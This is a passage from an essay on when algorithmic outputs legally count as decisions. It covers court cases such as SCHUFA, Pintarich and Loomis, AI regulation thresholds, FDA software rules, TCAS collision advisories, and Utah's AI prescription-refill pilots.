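In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The regulation does not define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly, and the CJEU concluded that calculating a score could count as one. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. Third, the effect must be significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases",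 and the CJEU held that this effect was significant enough.

The CJEU therefore ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. This means the decision is made when the software produces the score. If the decision had been the bank's later refusal, SCHUFA could have argued that it was not solely automated whenever a bank employee had reviewed the application. Under the ruling, such a review does not change SCHUFA's position because it happens after the decision.

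The judges worried about a gap in legal protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to settle that question.

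Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that follows it but only information at one that weighs it against pay slips and savings. The scoring company might not know how a particular bank uses its scores. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own.

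The CJEU extended the duty to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA's original answer to OQ would probably not meet this standard.

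In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the contract exception in Article 22 that would let a company use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but would not change what counts as a decision.

### The tax letter that decided nothing

An Australian court reached a very different result in a case about a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, spoke to Pintarich and the accountant, and believed he had agreed only to let Pintarich pay the tax by the end of January 2015 while the office considered the interest.

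Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". This was about A$318,000 less than the total debt. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office refused to waive most of the interest.

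In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

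AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to a judge's reasoning in *Semunigus*, an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about when it became final. The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged that their case was different but thought the test still applied.

The majority also accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. An agency that wanted to disown a letter would usually have to produce evidence that the letter did not reflect a real conclusion. The court refused to let Pintarich add claims based on contract and on the promise in the letter, because those claims should have been made at trial. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that Australia's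 highest court declined to hear a further appeal that October.

Justice Kerr dissented. Celantano had the legal power to waive the interest, though he wrongly believed he needed a senior officer's approval for such a large sum. He was dealing with Pintarich's request as part of his job, and he deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared this with an official who dictates one thing, then signs a mistyped letter without checking it. An agency could not disown that letter by proving the official had meant something else. Kerr also noted that the bank had lent money because of the letter.

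Kerr thought the assumption that a human mind lies behind every decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on software for bulk decisions, so Kerr doubted that similar cases would be rare.

The majority was reasonably concerned that a template error could waive a large tax debt that no official had agreed to waive. The statute allowed a waiver only if the tax office was satisfied that certain conditions applied, and nobody had considered whether they did. But the majority's test lets an agency benefit from its own inattention. If Celantano had read the letter and approved it after briefly considering the interest, Pintarich would have had a much stronger case.

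### A risk score in a sentencing report

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a human judge had clearly made the decision, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to determine how far a risk score could influence it. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including attempting to flee a traffic officer. His sentencing report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

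The Wisconsin court held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

The court also required any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include a written warning to judges that the company keeps its method secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

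Loomis lost because the sentencing judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but nobody can check, because a person who has already seen a high score may honestly find the other evidence more alarming. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges could "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them. Judges may find that distinction hard to apply to their own reasoning.

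### Thresholds in current laws

Newer rules on AI and automated decisions set a threshold in advance.

| Rule | Threshold | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system poses a significant risk, including by "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision | Whether a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses counts as high-risk |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 | Whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Whether a federal agency must follow minimum risk-management practices |
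| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Whether the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Whether people get notice, an explanation of a refusal and a chance of human review |
| California's automated-decision rules | Whether technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | Whether people get notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
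| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there is "no meaningful human involvement" | Whether people can get human intervention and contest the decision |
| US medical device law, section 520(o) | Whether the software is meant to let a clinician "independently review the basis" of its advice | Whether the software can escape regulation as a medical device |

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, exam grading and credit scoring. A listed system can avoid high-risk status if, for example, it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception is of little use to a company that scores borrowers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products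 that other EU safety laws already cover.

M-25-21 is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies, and it applies mainly to government, not private companies (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). It replaced the Biden administration's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* summarises the resulting duties, and ML Strategies (2025) lists access to credit among the areas covered.

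The "principal basis" threshold is higher than Colorado's. Suppose an agency weighs an AI score equally with four other factors. The score is probably not a principal basis for the result. But if the score changes the result from acceptance to refusal, it is more than a minimal factor and has affected the outcome, so Colorado's law would cover it.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

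Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output can "materially influence" a decision by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. After refusing someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. The person refused can then ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

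The definition requires a reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision, considers the underlying evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The last requirement will be hard to enforce from results alone, because someone who confirms 98 refusals out of 100 may be defaulting to the system, or may be checking carefully and finding that it was usually right.

In California and the UK, whether the law treats a recommendation as the decision depends on what the human does. Under California's rules, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If so, the technology has not substantially replaced human decision-making, even if the person agrees with its output nearly every time. An earlier draft of the rules would also have covered a score that a person used as a "key factor",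 but the state's privacy agency dropped that language in 2025.

The UK statute does not define "meaningful", though it lets ministers make regulations on the subject. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Under both approaches, companies benefit from giving their staff the time and power to disagree. But a company may still describe a meaningful review in its procedures and then give staff only 30 seconds per case.

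### Can the clinician check the reasoning?

American medical device law focuses on the design of the software. Under a 2016 act of Congress, a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must be meant to support a health professional's decisions. It must also be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

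*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued it on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected information about the particular patient for the clinician.

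Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. A program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may avoid regulation, but one that uses the same information to predict a heart problem in the next 24 hours is a device.

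Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental and notes that they rest on the same statute. The most practical change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate the software, because one answer looks more like a directive than a set of options does. The FDA still holds that a specific directive fails the third condition. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

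An AI that reads lung scans is a medical device, however well it explains its results, because it analyses medical images. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor can remain unregulated if the doctor can follow its reasoning. The test doesn't depend on whether doctors actually do this, so a well-documented program could still qualify as advice in a clinic where every doctor accepts its first suggestion without reading the explanation.

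### One loan score under eleven tests

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an outside company that keeps its formula secret. Each score comes with a recommendation to lend or refuse. A clerk spends about two minutes on each application and can override the recommendation, but follows it in 980 of every 1,000 cases. Several of the tests do not apply to private lenders, so for those tests the table shows what their reasoning would imply if they did.

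| Test | What it measures | Result for the loan score |
|---|---|---|
| *Bennett v. Spear* | The legal consequences of rejecting the advice | Advice, because the clerk can override it without penalty |
| *McLouth* and *Appalachian Power* | Whether the institution treats the advice as settled | Probably binding, if managers discourage overrides |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender draws on the score | The score is a decision by the scoring company |
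| *Pintarich* | Whether a person reached a conclusion | The clerk's refusal is the decision |
| *Loomis* | Whether the score determines the result | The clerk may consider it but needs other reasons to refuse |
| EU AI Act | The type of system and its influence | High-risk, because it profiles borrowers |
| M-25-21 | Whether the score is a principal basis | High-impact, if the lender is a federal agency |
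| Colorado | Whether the score affects the outcome | Covered |
| California | Whether a person analyses the case | Depends on what the clerk does in the two minutes |
| UK | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Also depends on the clerk, but heavy use of profiling counts against the lender |
| FDA | Whether the user can check the reasoning | Fails, because the formula is secret |

California's answer will often make no practical difference to banks, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. In Colorado, a lender that sends the refusal notice that federal credit law requires need not send a second one if the first contains the necessary information.

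Now suppose the lender gives the clerk 20 minutes per case, full access to the applicant's bank statements and proper training. The clerk still follows 980 recommendations out of 1,000, because the scores are usually right. The lender would almost certainly fall outside California's rules and would have a good argument that it falls outside the UK's. Nothing would change under Colorado's law or the EU AI Act. The score would still fail the FDA's test, because the clerk still couldn't see the formula.

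The effect on the SCHUFA test is less clear, because a high rate of agreement does not prove that the lender drew strongly on the score. Suppose two clerks each review the 1,000 cases and reject 20 recommendations, an override rate of 2 percent. Without seeing the score, the first clerk would have disagreed with it in 100 cases, so the score changed 80 results. The second clerk would have disagreed in the same 20 cases without seeing the score, so it changed none.

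The phrase "draws strongly" describes the first clerk much better than the second. The CJEU was persuaded by the fact that low scores nearly always led to refusals, but that could be true of both clerks. To show that its clerks were exercising their own judgment, a lender could have them record a provisional decision on a random sample of applications before seeing the score.

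## Can a machine's output bind people without a human signature?

The clerk in the lending example could reject any recommendation. Airline pilots have far less freedom to reject the output of their collision-avoidance system, even though that output is officially called a "resolution advisory". No person approves the advisory before it reaches the cockpit, and pilots must follow it even when an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

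### An advisory that pilots must obey

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how quickly they are approaching. If a collision could be roughly 15 to 35 seconds away, it issues a resolution advisory, in which a recorded voice calls out "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". When both aircraft carry the system, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

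On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of the system that warns controllers of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board each aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian first officer pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own instruction to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

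The aircraft collided because the DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller. They would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. If both had followed TCAS, the Russian jet would have passed above the DHL jet. The controller had given the DHL crew no instruction, so if both had followed the controller, the DHL jet would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Russian jet would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

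Germany's accident investigation bureau reported in 2004 that the rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Russian aircraft's operations manual described the controller's instructions as a primary safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid, while the manufacturer's guide warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide in January 2001, and the violent evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

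The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once they report the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until they report that the conflict is over.

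The case for obeying TCAS is stronger than Raz's case for obeying the lifeguard, because it would hold even if the controller were as accurate as TCAS. Two crews with only seconds to act need to follow the same source, and TCAS issues instructions to both at once. A pilot who weighs the advisory against other evidence also makes the other crew's advisory less reliable, because that crew is counting on the pilot to manoeuvre as instructed.

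The advisory gets its authority from a rule that people adopted in advance, as the camera measurement does in baseball's ball-strike system. Officials approved the equipment and the procedures, so nobody has to approve each advisory. This suits TCAS because engineers can test its logic on millions of simulated encounters, and its output is little more than "up" or "down", which is simpler than most medical or legal decisions.

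### A diagnosis that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first AI system to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

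*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system at ten primary care sites on 900 adults with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. For comparison, an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

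The researchers could compare the two results for 819 participants. The reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of those cases (87.4 percent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5 percent). A positive result was therefore correct in 173 of 238 cases (73 percent) and a negative result in 556 of 581 (96 percent). These last two figures depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 10 percent of patients had it, about 48 percent of the software's positive results and 98 percent of its negative ones would be correct.

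A negative result settles more than a positive one. A specialist will examine a patient who tests positive and can correct a false alarm. But a patient who tests negative may not have their eyes examined again for a year, so the software's result is final for the 25 cases it missed.

A family doctor who buys the system because they cannot read retinal photographs is unable to catch its mistakes. The company therefore accepts liability for the system's performance when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. A clinic can still be at fault if it uses the software on the wrong patients or fails to pass on a referral.

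The AMA also maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work, and since 2022 these have come with a classification of medical AI:

- *Assistive* software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious patch on a scan, but draws no conclusion from it.
- *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way, but a physician still has to interpret the result.
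- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

The AMA further divides autonomous software by what happens after it reaches a conclusion. At the lowest level, nothing follows until a physician acts, while at the highest, the software starts treatment and a physician must step in to stop it.

LumineticsCore and several competitors are on the US market, and clinics have had a dedicated billing code for AI retinopathy tests since 2021. Adoption began slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for these tests up to mid-2023, though some 38 million people in the US have diabetes.

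### Utah agrees not to enforce its rules

A prescription, unlike a diagnosis, authorises a pharmacist to hand over a drug. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that software from the company Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

Utah allows Doctronic to use AI to authorise prescription renewals for the state's residents, although the software has no licence. Under a 2024 law, the state can set aside its rules for one company for a limited trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is headed "Draft". The state's licensing division promises to "forgo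 any enforcement action" for unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Injured patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and the state can end the arrangement at any time for any reason.

Each refill also carries a physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician signs and approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system. The office adds that the usual licensing standards for those physicians have not changed. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division also promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician solely for being the named prescriber, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient. An engineer who sealed drawings this way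 would not be in responsible charge of them.

The physician's name still matters in a malpractice case, and it gives the pharmacist someone to call. But for a refill that no physician has read, the name shows who set up or supervises the process, and the state has given up part of its power to discipline that person.

### How a refill gets approved

A patient who wants a refill first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software compares the photo with Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. It cannot change a dose or start a new drug, and both the patient and the pharmacist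 can ask for a physician.

The list of eligible medicines had 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It includes common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression and contraception, as well as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

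The last exclusion is less clear than it sounds. The same memorandum notes that kidney function matters for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before the software can renew blood thinners. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state has since removed it and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

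The agreement reduces the physicians' role in phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends prescriptions directly and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase, so that each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can advance.

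Between phase one and phase two, the software moves from the AMA's lowest level of autonomy towards its highest. A physician has to approve a refill before the patient can get it in phase one, but in phase two may discover a mistake only after the patient has taken the first pills.

Samples this small cannot rule out rare harms. If one refill in 1,000 would seriously harm someone, a sample of 250 would have a 78 percent chance of containing no such case (0.999²⁵⁰), and a sample of 1,250 would have a 29 percent chance. Reviewers who look for unsafe reasoning can improve on these odds by spotting it before it hurts anyone.

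### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. In the other cases, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the recommendation. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

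For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Software sent the case to a physician instead | 280 |
| Physician thought this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is biased in the software's favor. Cases that the first physician approved did not get a second review, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If a second physician had reviewed those cases too and questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only 83 percent of the recommended renewals.

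A reviewer's disagreement with the software does not prove that the software was wrong, since physicians also disagree with each other. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah said reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. But Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and they judged each renewal from information the software gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not know that anything was missing. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

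Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that reviewers thought it had escalated too cautiously. More people would then get their medicine quickly. But changing the threshold would also change the system that physicians had been testing, and some of the extra approvals would probably be mistakes.

About three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, so the system described as "the first AI to legally prescribe" had not yet sent a refill without a physician's approval. The agreement's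 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of it only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a physician must check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

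The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It suggested that the 11 members who signed the letter had sidestepped the state's open meetings law, and reminded the board that it "serves in an advisory capacity". The people with the most medical expertise could therefore only advise on whether software should have the power to prescribe, and officials could reject their advice.

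The state's reply is convincing about phase one, in which a physician checks each refill, but it does not address the objection to the later phases. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) put that objection more precisely, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

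Physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, as Michelle Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). With easier refills, a patient's rising blood pressure could go unnoticed. The software also does not normally have access to laboratory results or a doctor's notes. In its memorandum, the state concedes that such records matter most in long-term care, which is what the pilot covers.

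The state's best reply is that ordinary refills are often no more careful. Busy clinics may approve them in batches, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so strictly requiring records could shut out the people who most need the service. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but let them decline both. Letting patients decline both is reasonable for a low-risk drug they have taken for years, but harder to defend for a blood thinner.

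Mello's criticism of Doctronic's terms of service had more effect. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for the pilot's patients. The state now bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or self-insure.

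### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which AI issues a patient's first prescription for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The software can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

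ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the program's stages. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, a stage that lasts at least four weeks. The software then issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

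Utah has also approved a refill pilot, with its own thresholds, by Legion Health, a mental health company. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to send patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | Renew mental health drugs | Start and renew acne treatments |
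| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10 percent a month | Monthly random sample | 10 percent a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement needed to leave the first phase | No figure in the agreement | Over 98 percent | 95 percent |

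Doctronic's 91 percent would not have met either of the other companies' thresholds, although its reviewers may have been stricter or its cases harder.

State approval may not be enough to make an AI-issued prescription valid. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA clearance, and whether it can prescribe at all. Federal law requires that a prescription come from "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug. Utah sends every prescription under a physician's licence, which may satisfy that wording, though a court might still ask what the physician did.

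### An AI draft and a human award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims and lets them correct the summaries, then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final version.

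Once an arbitrator signs an award, US courts will normally enforce it without checking whether it was right. They can set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or the arbitrator exceeding their powers. If the software misreads a contract and the arbitrator misses the mistake, the losing party may have no way to correct it.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve* (2025), a consumer asked a federal court to set aside an award because the arbitrator had allegedly relied on ChatGPT to write it. The consumer argued that the parties had agreed to a decision by a human. That argument is weaker against the association's service, because the parties knowingly choose the software. They could still complain if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, since they also chose a human reviewer.

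Even without a human reviewer, two companies could make a program's output binding between themselves by agreeing to pay whatever sum it calculates, just as many contracts tie prices to a published index. A court could enforce that agreement as an ordinary contract, but the companies can't give the figure the force of an arbitration award unless the law allows it. French law on domestic arbitration, for example, allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

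### Should an AI system hold a licence?

Utah's arrangement depends on a promise not to enforce the rules and on using a physician's name. Recognising the software as a practitioner would be more direct. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

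*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) suggests adapting the way states license clinicians to medical AI. A system would have to pass tests, work under supervision and remain under review once in use. This approach is appealing because a device approval usually covers a specific use, while a general medical AI can discuss almost any complaint, much like a doctor. A licence could define which conditions the system may treat and could be suspended quickly if it performed badly. Utah's phases already resemble the supervised years of a doctor's training.

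Licensing software would differ from licensing doctors in several ways. Medical exams assume that anyone who can answer the questions also has the ordinary abilities of a medical school graduate, but software may pass and still fail at something no examiner thought to test. A software update can also change how a system handles thousands of cases overnight, whereas a doctor works in roughly the same way from week to week. And a licensed system could repeat the same mistake in every clinic that used it, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

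Any penalty would still have to fall on the company. A licence in the software's name could even weaken accountability if the company argued that the "practitioner" had made the mistake. The tribunal in Air Canada's case rejected a similar argument. Licensing the company to operate a named version of the system would avoid this problem and leave someone to sue. The licence could require insurance, new tests after each major update and reports of every serious error.

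Some legislatures have instead restricted what AI may decide. An August 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting work. The law keeps a person responsible for each patient, but it also rules out a trial like Utah's that might show whether the software is safe.

### Proofs that need no trusted author

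In mathematics, people can accept a machine's answer without giving the machine any authority. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the author is a famous professor, a student or an AI. Anyone can run it again, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the author.

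The checker does not verify that the formal theorem is the one people wanted. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic can mean something different. An author could also leave a gap in the proof marked with a placeholder, or add a convenient axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes both, but people still have to read the definitions and the final statement.

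A famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

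Both results are true, but they answer different questions. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem allows an outside force, while a physicist may care more about a fluid left to itself. Someone reading the formal version of either theorem has to check whether it includes a force, how smooth the starting flow must be and what counts as a solution. These definitions may fill a few pages when the proof runs to many thousands of lines, so human experts can reasonably check them.

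The same method could show that a computer chip's design meets a written specification. It is much less useful for a prescription, because nobody has a complete formal definition of the right drug for a patient, and the patient may have forgotten to mention a symptom.

Even in mathematics, some official decisions require more than a correct proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, considers an award only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. If a proof assistant's kernel verifies that the theorem follows from the axioms, the institute must still decide whether to award the prize.

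## Why do people who may reject a recommendation stop doing so?

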